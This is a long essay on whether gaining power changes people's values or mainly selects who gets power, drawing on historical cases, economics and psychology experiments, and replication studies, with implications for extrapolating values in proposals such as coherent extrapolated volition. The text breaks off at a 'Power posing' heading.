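# How acquiring power changes people's values, and what that means for extrapolating them

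## Power, values and value extrapolation

People who gain power often act differently from how they acted, or promised to act, before they had it. Historians and psychologists disagree about why. Some think power changes what people care about. Others think it frees people to do what they wanted all along, or that they have to act differently to stay in office. The disagreement matters for value extrapolation, the attempt to work out what a person would want under better conditions, such as with more knowledge and more time to think. An extrapolation has to start from a person's values, and if those depend on how much power the person holds, it is unclear which version of the person to start from.

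Suppose a reformer runs for president against a man who has held the office for twenty years. She promises to serve two terms and go home, and as far as her friends can tell she means it. In her eighth year her party amends the constitution, she signs the amendment, and she wins a third term, explaining that the reforms would not survive her departure. (Real leaders have broken term limits in much this way.) At least five explanations fit these facts:

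- She was always like this. She wanted to rule for as long as she could, and the promise was a way of getting in. Power did nothing to her; elections favour people who want office badly. This is a selection effect, a difference between the powerful and everyone else that existed before they had power.
- Power removed a restraint. She had a taste for command, perhaps no stronger than most people's, and colleagues, courts and the fear of losing kept her from indulging it. By the eighth year little stood in her way. Psychologists call this disinhibition.
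- Staying in power demanded it. She prosecuted the old president's allies, and she expects her successor to prosecute hers. She would happily go home if home were safe.
- The people around her misinformed her. Her ministers, who would lose their jobs along with her, told her that the country would collapse under anyone else, and she believed them.
- Her values changed. As a candidate she cared about the peaceful handover of power for its own sake. Eight years later she does not, or she cares more about being obeyed, and no new fact about the country accounts for the difference.

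Several of these explanations can hold at once. For instance, a country might tend to elect people whose values will be changed by holding office. The differences between the explanations matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a leader would want on reflection, though they may hardly matter to a voter who wants her gone.

### Power and the sense of power

Power here means control over resources, rewards or punishments that other people depend on. This is close to the usual definition in social psychology. *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?* (Tost, 2015) defines power as asymmetric control over valued resources, and counts approval, information and affection as resources, along with money and physical safety.

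The definition has critics. Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power*, prefer to define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will on others, because a charismatic leader can influence followers without controlling their pay or safety. Tost answers that influencing people differs from enforcing one's will on them, and that enforcement always depends on some resource. For example, a colleague who wants neither a respected team member's approval nor the team's will probably ignore that member's order. Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025), in *Redefining power in social psychology*, accept resource control as one dimension of power, the visible one, but add the ability to decide which issues people discuss at all and the ability to shape what people regard as natural or inevitable.

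These are fair points, but the narrower definition has one advantage here, which is that it leaves open how free the powerful person is. A president may control the treasury and the police and still have very little discretion, because her generals could remove her. If power meant discretion, she would count as weak, and it would be hard even to suggest that high office forced her to act as she did.

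The *sense* of power is how powerful a person feels, which can differ from how much power they hold. Tost cites a review of research on people who feel powerless while holding positions of power, and an experiment in which giving people power and making them feel powerful had different effects on their behaviour. Some people are also disposed to feel powerful whatever their position in a hierarchy. The distinction affects how to interpret the evidence, because many laboratory studies manipulate only the feeling, for example by asking participants to recall a time when they had power over someone. The effects of power also seem to depend on whether people see it as something they earned or something others entrusted to them, as in surveys and experiments in Japan and the United States described by Bettache and colleagues.

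### Values, context and conduct

A person's values are what they care about for its own sake. Values differ from beliefs (what the person takes to be true), incentives (what they stand to gain or lose) and conduct (what they do). Conduct results from values, beliefs and incentives together, so it cannot reveal values by itself. For example, a president may stay in office because she values command, because she believes her successor would start a war, or because she would face prison if she left.

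Sturm and Antonakis argue that much of the fieldwork on power and corruption cannot rule out that corrupt people seek power in the first place. For example, a study that finds more cheating among managers than among their staff measures only conduct, and its result is equally consistent with the job making people cheat and with cheaters being more likely to become managers.

Asking people for their reasons does not settle the matter either. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which sets out the best-known extrapolation proposal, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man named Fred who decides to kill a man named Steve. Fred says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but the actual cause is that Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and would be horrified at his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that helping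 Fred does not include killing Steve. That conclusion is attractive, but it assumes that Fred's hope is more truly his than his hatred.

We can write *v*(*x* | *c*) for the value a person puts on outcome *x* when judging from context *c*, which includes how much power they hold and how secure it is. Their values are fixed if *v* does not vary with *c*, and context-dependent if it does. If their values are fixed, moving from campaigning for office to holding it does not change how they evaluate a given outcome, as long as they have the same information.

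For the president, let *x* be a peaceful handover after two terms and *y* a third term, let *a* be the context of a candidate and *b* the context of a president in her eighth year. The claim that her values changed is the claim that

*v*(*x* | *a*) > *v*(*y* | *a*), but *v*(*x* | *b*) < *v*(*y* | *b*).

A reversed ranking is the clearest sign of change, because there is no obvious common unit for comparing the strength of a candidate's wish with the strength of a president's. The outcomes must also be described in full. "She hands over power and lives quietly" and "she hands over power and goes to prison" are different outcomes, and a president who dreads prison but still longs for the quiet life has not changed her values. The situation she is judging *about* is also distinct from *c*. A candidate can consider, from *a*, whether she would want her future self to stay on, and her answer may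 differ from the one her future self gives.

The notation is a simplification. Yudkowsky warns that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", and real people have mixed feelings that no single number captures. Still, it shows that the first four of the five explanations are compatible with fixed values, and only the last requires *v* to change with *c*. If the president was always like this, she ranked *y* above *x* from the start and hid it. If power removed a restraint, the desire was already there and became easier to act on. If staying in power demanded it, leaving now led to a worse outcome than before. If her ministers misled her, she was wrong about which outcome would follow from which choice.

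### Acton's letter

Lord Acton wrote the most quoted sentence on power and character, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", in a letter of 5 April 1887, during an argument with Mandell Creighton about how to write history. Acton, a Catholic historian, had reviewed two volumes of Creighton's *History of the Papacy* for the *English Historical Review*, which Creighton edited. Liberty Fund's *Acton on Moral Judgements in History* records that Acton's covering letter called the review "the work of an enemy". In their letters that April (*Acton-Creighton Correspondence*), the two argued over whether historians should judge popes and kings by the standard they apply to everyone else. Acton read Creighton as presuming that rulers did no wrong. He led up to his sentence on corruption by replying that any presumption should run against holders of power, and more strongly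 the more power they held.

People often leave out "tends to" when they quote Acton. With those words, the first half of his sentence allows for exceptions, though the second half does not. Acton was proposing a rule for judging historical figures, and he didn't explain how power corrupts. His next sentence adds that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence without authority, and that authority makes them worse. The first claim looks more like selection than corruption.

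Creighton's reply, four days later, leans on other explanations. The rulers he studied were men like himself, he wrote, "sorely tempted by the possession of power" and at the same time hemmed in by the institutions they represented, popes most of all. He added that what they did was not always what they thought they were doing. So the two men had most of the five explanations on the table in 1887, without any means of telling them apart. Acton did see that conduct was a poor guide. His notes of advice to historians include the maxim that true sentiments test character better than conduct does, and he recommended private letters as evidence for that reason. (The same notes also have the final judgment on a man rest on his worst action, so he was not entirely consistent about this.)

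The historian Herbert Butterfield later remarked, in a passage reproduced by Eliohs, an online library of historiography, that Acton's thesis could excuse a historical figure as easily as condemn one. If office corrupts whoever holds it, some of the blame shifts from the person to the office. Extrapolating a person's values raises a similar problem, because somebody has to decide whether the wishes a person acquires in office are their own or a product of the office.

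### Value extrapolation

The simplest case of extrapolation involves no moral change. In Yudkowsky's paper, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does what he asked but doesn't really help him, because he would have asked for box B had he known. Yudkowsky uses "decision" for what Fred asks for and "volition" for what he would ask for under better conditions. Extrapolation is the step from the decision to the volition. In this case, it only requires correcting one false belief, and everything else about Fred stays the same, including how much he values diamonds.

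Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate the wishes of all of humanity and have a very capable AI act on the result. He describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster ...". The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes converge and support one another, and it would extrapolate and interpret those wishes as people want it to. The diamond example falls under knowing more, and Fred's hatred of Steve falls under being more the people we wished we were. Growing up together means modelling people as they influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, lists similar improvements: knowing everything the AI knows, thinking as fast as it does, and having perfect self-knowledge and better self-control.

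Philosophers have objections to idealised selves of this kind that are unrelated to power, but power raises a further difficulty. If a very capable system carries out someone's wishes, that person has in effect received great power, even if they hold no office and give no orders. When the idealised Fred is asked what should happen to the world, his answer will be carried out, yet neither version of the formula specifies how much power he should imagine himself to have, or whether anyone could take it from him.

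Yudkowsky partly anticipated this problem. He notes that most successful revolutions fail at the last step, "being nice", and insists that the programmers of such a system deserve no larger vote than anyone else. CEV spreads influence over everybody, so no one person's response to power decides the outcome. The problem is much greater when a system serves one person or a small group. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an online essay from 2026, mainly argues that even a bad ruler's extrapolated values would probably lead to a pretty good future, and a far better one than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. One supporting argument is that much of what looks like evil in autocrats comes from the demands of their position, so a ruler who no longer needs to keep power is importantly different from the same ruler with more of it. One commenter was less hopeful, and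 described the person whose extrapolated wishes a superintelligence carries out as becoming a god. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* adds a concern about selection, because a person who decides to seize control is probably less moral than average. The Putin essay concedes some such correlation but holds that the climb to the top selects mostly for competence. Both positions rest more on judgment than on measurement, and which is closer to the truth depends on how much each of the five explanations accounts for.

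In the example of the president and her third term, each explanation has different consequences for extrapolating her values. If she always wanted to rule, extrapolation preserves that desire unless reflection removes it, and the choice of whose values to extrapolate matters more than how much power they hold when asked. If power removed a restraint, extrapolating her values requires deciding whether the desire or the restraint better represents what she cares about. If she changed because staying in power required it, imagining her safe from rivals and prosecutors should remove most of the difference between the candidate and the president. If her ministers misinformed her, she is in the same position as Fred with the boxes, and accurate information corrects the error. If her values changed, the candidate and the president may give different answers even when given the same facts, so extrapolating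 her values requires a reason to favor one set of answers over the other.

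## Whether power changes people or selects them

Selection alone can make misuse of power more common among officials than it would be among people in general. Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 adults would misuse power if they had it, and they are five times as likely as the other 900 to reach high office. If 5% of the 100 and 1% of the 900 reach it, the town has 5 officials who misuse their power and 9 who don't. About 36% of officials then misuse power, compared with the 10% of adults who would, although nobody in the town has changed.

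More generally, if a share *m* of people would misuse power, and they are *r* times as likely as others to reach it, their share among the powerful is

*rm* / (*rm* + 1 − *m*).

A large *r* can build up from small biases. If people who would misuse power are one and a half times as likely as others to win each of four promotions, they are about five times as likely to win all four (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06), and they again make up 36% of those at the top. A study of any one of those promotions would find only a slight bias.

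Suppose instead that in a second town everyone has the same chance of reaching office, but office corrupts two in seven of the people who would otherwise have behaved well. The share of officials who misuse their power is again 36%, so a survey of officials would give the same result in both towns. To tell the towns apart, researchers need to know what the officials were like before they took office, or what similar people who missed out on office are like now.

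Knowing what people were like before they gained power may still not show whether power changed their values, because a disposition to misuse power can stay hidden until a person has it. A clerk who would embezzle if he controlled the accounts has no opportunity to do so. When he becomes treasurer and starts stealing, his colleagues think he has become dishonest, but his values may not have changed.

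### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a billionaire before he was thirty, and said he would give nearly all of his money away to do as much good as possible. In 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding his customers. In *Does power corrupt?*, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that he was a ruthless utilitarian all along rather than an idealist whom money ruined. She thinks he was willing to stake everything on double-or-nothing gambles both before and while he had his billions, and she bets that he still is now that they are gone. She sees him as an example of "the corrupt gain power", which she suspects is a more robust pattern in general than power corrupting people. She argues that people who are unusually hungry for power tend to be worse than average, and that the very powerful are mostly people who wanted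 power badly enough to sacrifice norms and comfort for it.

This evidence is one person's judgment of one man's character. It also has the same problem as the example of the clerk and the treasurer. Before they have customers, someone who would always have taken customers' money looks much the same as someone who became willing to take it only after years of wealth and praise. Cotra thinks the word "corrupt" only partly fits, since much of the danger came from an ideology he sincerely held.

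She also points out that the two patterns seem to have opposite implications for good people. They should avoid power if it corrupts, but seek it if corrupt people are merely more likely to gain it, to make up for them. One of her readers replied with a version of the selection arithmetic, imagining being 90% sure of using power well and having a 5% chance of getting it. If the bad versions of oneself are much more likely to succeed, the reader would misuse power in perhaps 30% to 50% of the cases where the reader gets it (an *r* of between about 4 and 9). The reader concludes that it is better not to try.

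I think the reply is half right. It shows that selection can be a warning to people who are unsure of their own character, so the two patterns are less opposed than Cotra suggests. But if somebody will hold the office anyway, the other contenders have been through the same selection, and a person with no special knowledge of their own character is no worse a choice than the others. The reader's conclusion is more convincing for power that would not otherwise exist, such as a new fortune, and for offices where a bad holder does much more harm than a good one does good.

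Cotra allows that power can damage a good person in other ways. People who want favours stay on good terms with the powerful, which distorts what the powerful believe. A comfortable life makes it harder to choose work that would mean giving up the comfort. Some people have to do harm to get or keep power. Another reader adds that power can tempt people to postpone using it. A politician who stays quiet now to save her influence for a more important fight can always tell herself that the important fight is still to come. Getting used to comfort might count as a change of values, but the rest could change how someone behaves even if their values stayed the same.

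### Who wants public office

Economists have tried to measure the first step of selection by testing whether dishonest people are more likely to want government jobs. To do this, they have to measure dishonesty in people who have not yet held a position they could abuse.

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, used dice to measure cheating. They asked 669 final-year students from seven universities in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times each and report the results, paying more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that any particular student lied, but honest rolls add up to 147 on average and exceed about 173 only 1% of the time, so a very high total is strong evidence of cheating. About 34% of the students reported totals above that threshold.

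To check whether the dice game predicted dishonesty outside the experiment, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance Hanna and another colleague had monitored with random checks over two years. Nurses with above-median dice scores were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. Students who cheated in the game were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Students who were less generous in a separate task also tended to prefer government jobs.

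The selection here is real but weak. Read as a ratio, the 6.3% gives an *r* of about 1.06, which would raise a 10% share of cheats in the population to 10.6% among applicants. Wanting a job is only the first step towards power, and later steps could add to the bias or reduce it. The nurses, who already had government jobs, cheated far less than the students: about 9% of them were above the same cutoff. They differ from the students in many ways besides employment, so this doesn't show that government selects honest people, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring who gets government jobs from who wants them.

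Hanna and Wang's model of the choice helps explain why results might differ between countries. A graduate prefers a government job if

*w* + *g*(*P*, *C*) > *f*(*A*),

where *w* is the government wage and *f*(*A*) is what the graduate could earn in the private sector, which rises with ability *A*. The term *g* stands for everything else the government job offers. It rises with *P*, the graduate's taste for serving the public, and with *C*, their propensity to cheat, since a cheat can add bribes to the wage. The model therefore allows government to attract saints and crooks alike, and the mix depends on how much a crook can make there.

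In Denmark, which regularly ranks as the least corrupt country in the world, the pattern reverses. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) surveyed students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. The students won money by guessing dice rolls, but they saw each roll before reporting their guess. From how improbably often the students reported guessing correctly, Barfort and colleagues estimate that 14–17% barely cheated and 17–23% cheated practically all the time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two job choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others.

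Money seems to explain part of this. Danish public servants earn less than they could in private firms, and the students who cared most about pay were less honest and less interested in public service. Adjusting for generosity and concern with pay shrank the link between honesty and wanting a public job by 30%. When the researchers asked students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical wages, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. The sample is relevant to high office as well as clerical jobs, because every current deputy secretary in the Danish government, and about 40% of members of parliament, had a degree in one of the three subjects.

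Together, the two studies count against any general rule that corrupt people seek power. An Indonesian study that Barfort and colleagues cite found no relationship in either direction. Who seeks an office depends on what they expect to gain from it, which varies with pay, policing and custom. An office with enormous power and no oversight presumably offers a dishonest person more than a job in a Danish ministry does, but neither study tested that.

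The people who choose leaders also bias who gains power. In the laboratory game described in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, players elected representatives who decided how much to contribute towards a shared goal. Representatives who won re-election after the first game had contributed significantly less than those who lost it. Players tended to vote for candidates like themselves. Those who made selfish election pledges cast 71% of their votes for selfish candidates, and those who pledged to be fair cast 79% of theirs for fair ones. Some of this may not be selection for bad character, because a representative who bargains hard may be serving her voters faithfully.

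People can also gain power by cheating. In experiments reported in *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior*, people who lied to gain control over a sum of money then gave less of it to others. But when the recipients could veto the split, the liars offered more, apparently to avoid rejection. So selection may determine who gets power, while the checks on that power determine how much the selection affects what they do with it.

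### Dominance and dishonesty

Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, suggest that dominance could link power with dishonesty. They define dominance as a tendency to be forceful and fearless with other people in pursuit of power and advantage, and contrast it with prestige, the feeling that others respect and admire you. Across five studies with 1,366 participants, they asked whether dishonesty is associated with dominance, prestige or power itself.

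Two of the studies compared people who held power in their jobs with people who didn't. In one, 179 European employees threw a virtual die five times and reported the total. A total of 14 or more would qualify them for a better-paid task, but Kim and Guinote had rigged the die to give everyone 12. Sixty-three people, or 35%, claimed at least 14. In the other, 664 members of community Facebook groups in a large European city reported how far they had broken Covid-19 lockdown rules and how far they planned to. In both studies, the people with power at work scored about a third of a point higher than the rest on a seven-point dominance scale, and they broke the rules more.

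Dominance correlated weakly with dishonesty in all five studies, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.26. At 0.26, dominance accounts for about 7% of the variation in dishonesty. The results for power were less consistent. Power correlated weakly with rule-breaking in the two studies of real jobs. Two experiments assigned power at random. It had no clear effect in one, and in the other it made people slightly less inclined to excuse dishonesty once the analysis controlled for dominance and prestige. Prestige did not predict greater dishonesty in any of the five studies, and in that last experiment people who scored higher on prestige were also less inclined to excuse dishonesty.

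The title's claim, that dominance explains dishonesty more consistently than power does, therefore holds up. Kim and Guinote also make a stronger claim, that the link between power and dishonesty in real jobs arises largely because dominant people occupy the powerful jobs. Their evidence is that power was no longer a statistically significant predictor of dishonesty once they adjusted for dominance and prestige. But the coefficient for power fell by only about a sixth, from 0.36 to 0.30 among the employees and from 0.12 to 0.10 in the lockdown survey. A drop of that size is enough to move a result from just inside the usual threshold for significance to just outside it. Most of the association remained, and unless it is due to chance, something other than measured dominance must account for it.

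Timing is also a problem, because in both studies of real jobs Kim and Guinote measured dominance when people already had their positions. A manager might agree with the scale item "Others know it is better to let me have my way" because she is a manager. In the two experiments, they measured dominance a week or more in advance and found that dominant people generally liked having power more, but they assigned power effectively at random. So the studies show that dominant people want power and that powerful people are more dominant, but they don't show whether dominant people go on to gain power.

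The lockdown survey offers weak evidence that selection and disinhibition work together. More dominant people broke more rules if they had power at work, but dominance made no difference among people without power. This contrast just missed statistical significance, so it may be noise. If it is real, some people were already disposed to break rules, but only those with power acted on it.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

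The ideal experiment would assign high office by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. Close elections approximate this. Candidates who win in a landslide probably differ from those who lose in one, in charm, money, ruthlessness and much else. But candidates who win by ten votes are probably very similar, on average, to those who lose by ten, because rain in one village could have reversed the result. As long as nobody can control the count precisely, chance decides who takes office in these close races. If the winners and losers later behave differently, the election result is the most likely cause.

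Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. If *d* is a candidate's margin of victory, negative for those who lost, the estimated effect of office is the jump in average conduct at *d* = 0:

(average conduct as *d* approaches 0 from above) − (average conduct as *d* approaches 0 from below).

The design can give a different answer from a simple comparison. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020) applied it to mayoral candidates who had cases in small claims courts. Holding office seemed to be associated with more favourable rulings, but the jump at the threshold was not statistically significant, so the data do not establish that office itself swayed the judges. *On the Returns to Holding Political Office* (Berg, 2020) compared Swedish local politicians who just won a seat with candidates from the same party who just missed one, and found no effect on income in the short or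 long run. That fits the Danish finding that public service does not especially attract people who want money.

Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost council elections and had them play games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. In a standard game of this kind, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. The second player would earn the most by sending nothing back, so the amount they return measures how far they reciprocate. The politicians who held office reciprocated more than those who had narrowly lost, and Enemark and colleagues conclude that holding office caused the difference.

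This is the strongest evidence in this section that office changes how people act, because selection cannot easily explain it. All the participants had wanted office, and nearly all of their prior differences should average out. It doesn't show that office corrupted anyone, however, because politicians rely on reciprocity when they trade votes and help constituents as well as when they take bribes. A rise in reciprocity among councillors could make them better colleagues, more reliable in corrupt deals, or both. *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games* (Armand, Coutts and colleagues) found that citizens in northern Mozambique sent bribes to leaders who had been seen taking community money, and that these leaders were likely to reciprocate.

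It is also unclear whether their values changed. A councillor who returns a favour may have come to care about fairness for its own sake. She may instead have learned that people who return favours get more done, and carried the habit into the game without thinking about it. Incentives also affect conduct. In a laboratory election, Dalmia, Drazen and Ozbay found that wanting re-election can limit how far leaders repay the voters who chose them, though it doesn't remove the impulse. In the notation of the previous section, the Zambian result shows that conduct depends on holding office, but not whether *v* does.

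The design measures the gap between winners and losers, and changes in the losers can contribute to that gap. People who have just lost an election by a few votes may feel less inclined to return favours than they did before. Losing candidates also differ from ordinary citizens. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* notes that candidates in its sample often run again, and that people may treat them as important even when they are out of office. If the losers already had some of the influence that office brings, the comparison understates the effect of office.

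### People measured before and after

Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly over several years, can separate a person's starting point from later change. Researchers can't assign promotions at random, but they can use these surveys to check whether future leaders already differed from their colleagues.

In *Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations Between Personality and Becoming a Leader*, Asselmann, Holst and Specht used a long-running German household survey to compare 2,683 people who became leaders at work with more than 33,000 who did not. The future leaders were already more extraverted, emotionally stable, conscientious and willing to take risks in the years before they took charge, which is a selection effect. They also became more extraverted and more willing to take risks as the promotion approached. Afterwards, both traits declined and their self-esteem rose. The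 changes before promotion make simple before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret, because someone measured a year before a promotion may already be adapting to the job, or may be winning it because of a change with some other cause.

Li and colleagues (2021), in *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?*, compared employees who moved into leadership roles with similar employees who did not, in two longitudinal samples. The new leaders became more conscientious, and the greater demands of their jobs seemed to explain part of the increase. Asselmann, Holst and Specht found that conscientiousness fell after people became leaders, so the two studies disagree about the trait most relevant to a theory of responsible or corrupt leadership. Neither result looks much like Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt. Traits such as conscientiousness also describe how people typically behave,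 not what they value for its own sake, and an extremely conscientious official can serve almost any end.

In *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi and colleagues (2014) measured values themselves. They followed new police recruits, students starting degrees in psychology or business, and Poles who moved to Britain, repeatedly asking each group how much they cared about things such as security, achievement and helping others. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new setting early in the transition. For example, the people who joined the police already valued what police officers value. The migrants, whose circumstances had changed the most, showed clearer signs of adjusting their values to the new setting.

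None of the people in these studies held great power. The leaders were mostly ordinary managers and supervisors, who answered to someone above them and could lose their jobs, and the police recruits were at the bottom of a hierarchy. If Bardi and colleagues are right that values shift more when more of a person's life changes at once, then a promotion at work may be a poor guide to what happens to a head of state. Someone who takes over a country changes their home, daily work, prospects and the people around them within a few weeks, which is more like what the migrants went through than what the recruits did. That is a reason to expect values to change more at the top than the studies of managers suggest, though it doesn't show whether they would change for the worse.

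## How feeling powerful affects emotion, attention and restraint

Laboratory experiments can assign power at random, which close elections only approximate. If people assigned to be managers then behave differently from those assigned to be subordinates, the cause is the power or something else about the procedure. Most of these experiments draw on the approach-inhibition theory, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). According to this theory, power makes people less inhibited, so they might act differently even when nobody forces them to.

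### The approach-inhibition theory

People with power get more money, comfort and praise than others do, and fewer people can punish or obstruct them. Keltner and colleagues think these conditions activate the approach system, a set of mental processes for pursuing rewards. Powerless people face more threats and constraints, which in this theory activate the inhibition system. That system interrupts what a person is doing and makes them look out for danger.

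An active approach system makes powerful people feel more enthusiasm and pride, notice opportunities more than dangers, and rely more on quick impressions than on careful reasoning. These changes loosen restraint. For example, a prime minister will interrupt people in meetings if she is in a good mood, wants her bill passed and doesn't stop to think how she sounds. Her most junior minister, who is worried about his job, watches her face and says little.

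Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, a summary of the 2003 paper, includes the prediction that powerful people's behaviour reflects their own dispositions more closely because they have less need to adapt to others. If that is right, people's conduct in office is a better guide to their values than their conduct while rising to it. The theory also predicts that power loosens people's restraint less when they have to answer for their actions or could easily lose their position.

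Power can shift people's attention without changing their values. A president who overlooks a risk because she is thinking about the prize may weigh that risk as she did before, once somebody makes her consider it. The emotional part of the theory is harder to classify. If power makes her enjoy winning more, and she would still choose to win after considering everything, it is hard to say that only her attention has changed.

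The theory would be weakened if randomly giving people power left their emotion, attention and behaviour unchanged, or if power changed behaviour without affecting any of the steps in between. It would also be weakened if powerful people who are closely watched were as uninhibited as those nobody watches. But "approach" can cover many kinds of behaviour, which makes the theory harder to refute. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, counted both cooperation and corruption as approach behaviour, and helping people as inhibition.

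Some of the early evidence was also open to other explanations. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee cite research in which US Supreme Court justices reasoned in less complex ways when they were unanimous than when they were in a majority facing dissent. Power could explain the difference, but unanimous cases may also be easier.

One limit on the theory is that people seem to care how they got their power. In the four experiments of *Illegitimacy Moderates the Effects of Power on Approach*, powerful people showed more approach than powerless people only when the power was legitimate. When it was illegitimate, the powerless showed as much approach or more. People with illegitimate power may expect trouble, though, which would fit the theory's prediction about insecure positions.

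In *How Power Affects People*, Guinote (2016) accepts that power activates the approach system but disputes the effect. She argues that power makes people pursue whatever goal is most prominent more intensely, and that this goal is usually tied to their role or inclinations rather than to pleasure. On her account, a powerful official may work harder at a dull task, and good mood doesn't drive the behaviour. If power mainly makes people keener on pleasure and praise, its effects on a ruler look like a distortion that extrapolating the ruler's values might remove. If it mainly makes people pursue their existing goals harder, there may be little to remove.

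### Assigned roles and recalled power

The most direct way to create power in a laboratory is to put one participant in charge of others. In *From Power to Action*, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) told participants that a leadership questionnaire would determine who managed a task with Lego bricks, but assigned the roles at random. Managers would direct the builders, evaluate them in private and divide a $15 bonus. Before the building began, everyone played one hand of simulated blackjack, holding 16 against a dealer's 10. Players usually lose from this position, but they lose less often if they take another card. Twelve of the 13 managers took one, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates. In a separate group with no assigned roles, 10 of the 17 people took a card, about the same proportion as the subordinates. This suggests that having power made people more likely to act, rather than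 that lacking it held them back.

In the second method, participants only remember an experience of power. In another experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, some students wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. To reinforce the memory, the first group divided lottery tickets between themselves and another participant, while the second group guessed how someone else would divide them. Each student did this while a fan blew annoyingly at their chair. Of those who had recalled having power, 69% moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 42% of the others.

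Both results were only just statistically significant. If one more manager had declined the card, or one more student who recalled having power had put up with the fan, the difference in that experiment would have missed the usual threshold. In the Lego procedure, the experimenter also told managers that their answers showed they were the best suited to lead, and that praise could make people bolder by itself.

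The recall task became very popular anyway. It is cheap, takes a few minutes, and works with participants who have never managed anybody. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, cite a review of 399 experiments on power in which 54% of the manipulations used recall, role-play or similar methods. They worry that these methods create demand effects, in which participants guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly. A participant who rates their appetite for risk just after writing a page about being the boss can probably work out what the study is about.

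To test this, Khademi and colleagues compared the recall task with one that gave people a little real power without mentioning the word "power". One participant distributed five lottery tickets among five strangers and could keep none, while another only watched. In a pilot, 44% of people who did the recall task guessed that the study was about power or control, compared with 15% of those in the ticket task.

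The main experiment had about 1,600 participants and measured risk-taking in three ways. People described their own willingness to take risks, played a game in which they earned more by inflating a virtual balloon but lost the money if it burst, and chose between lotteries and safe payments. Power slightly increased people's self-reported willingness to take risks but had no significant effect on either of the two tasks with real money at stake.

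We would expect this if people were partly acting out a role, since describing oneself as daring carries no risk. We can learn much less from the experiment about high office. Each ticket had a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar, so the person in charge controlled about 50 cents in expected winnings. Yet the people who handed out the tickets rated their power at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, slightly above those who had recalled a real episode of power. It seems to take very little to make people report feeling powerful, so a large change in that rating doesn't prove that an experiment has recreated anything like the experience of ruling.

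Experimenters can also convey their expectations without meaning to. In work described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters’ Expectations May Shape Priming Results*, Gilder and Heerey varied both the reminder of power that participants received and the reminder that the experimenter believed they had received. The experimenter's belief changed how participants behaved, but the reminder itself did not. Small changes in wording may matter too. *Social and Personal Power* reports no effect of power on approach relative to a control group, and attributes this to a change in the instructions.

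Guinote's review, which predates the results of both Khademi and colleagues and Gilder and Heerey, concluded that the different ways of manipulating power generally have similar effects. But in many of these methods, researchers openly tell participants that they are powerful or powerless, so a shared flaw could explain the similar effects.

### Seeing things from another person's side

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues asked whether power makes people worse at imagining what others see. After the recall task, participants drew a capital E on their own foreheads. About 33% of those who had recalled having power drew the E so that it was readable to themselves but backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of those who had recalled someone having power over them. The test became a popular illustration of how power corrupts, partly because it is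 easy to picture.

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the test in person and adapted it for online participants in the United States and Britain. Results leaned in the predicted direction only in the American online sample. The overall odds ratio, which compares the odds of drawing a self-centred E in the two groups, was 0.85, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33. A ratio of 1 means no difference. That range allows for a small effect, but the original percentages imply a ratio of about 3.6, which is far outside it whichever group is the numerator.

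In a second experiment in the 2006 paper, participants imagined that a colleague, after a bad dinner, emailed the friend who had recommended the restaurant and called it "marvelous, just marvelous". Participants knew the colleague was being sarcastic, but the friend had no way to tell. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to think the friend would detect the sarcasm. The difference between the two groups was large (*d* = 0.77, measured in standard deviations), but the experiment involved only 42 students.

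Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the email test with 2,969 people, at 20 universities and online, after consulting the original researchers about the design. The difference fell to 0.03, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.10. About one sample in twenty showed a significant effect, roughly what chance alone would produce. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists the 2006 paper as having failed to replicate based on this test, but Ebersole and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the letter on the forehead.

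These experiments show that remembering a time when they had power probably has little effect on people's ability to see another point of view. A dictator may still misjudge what his subjects think because they are afraid to tell him.

### Power posing

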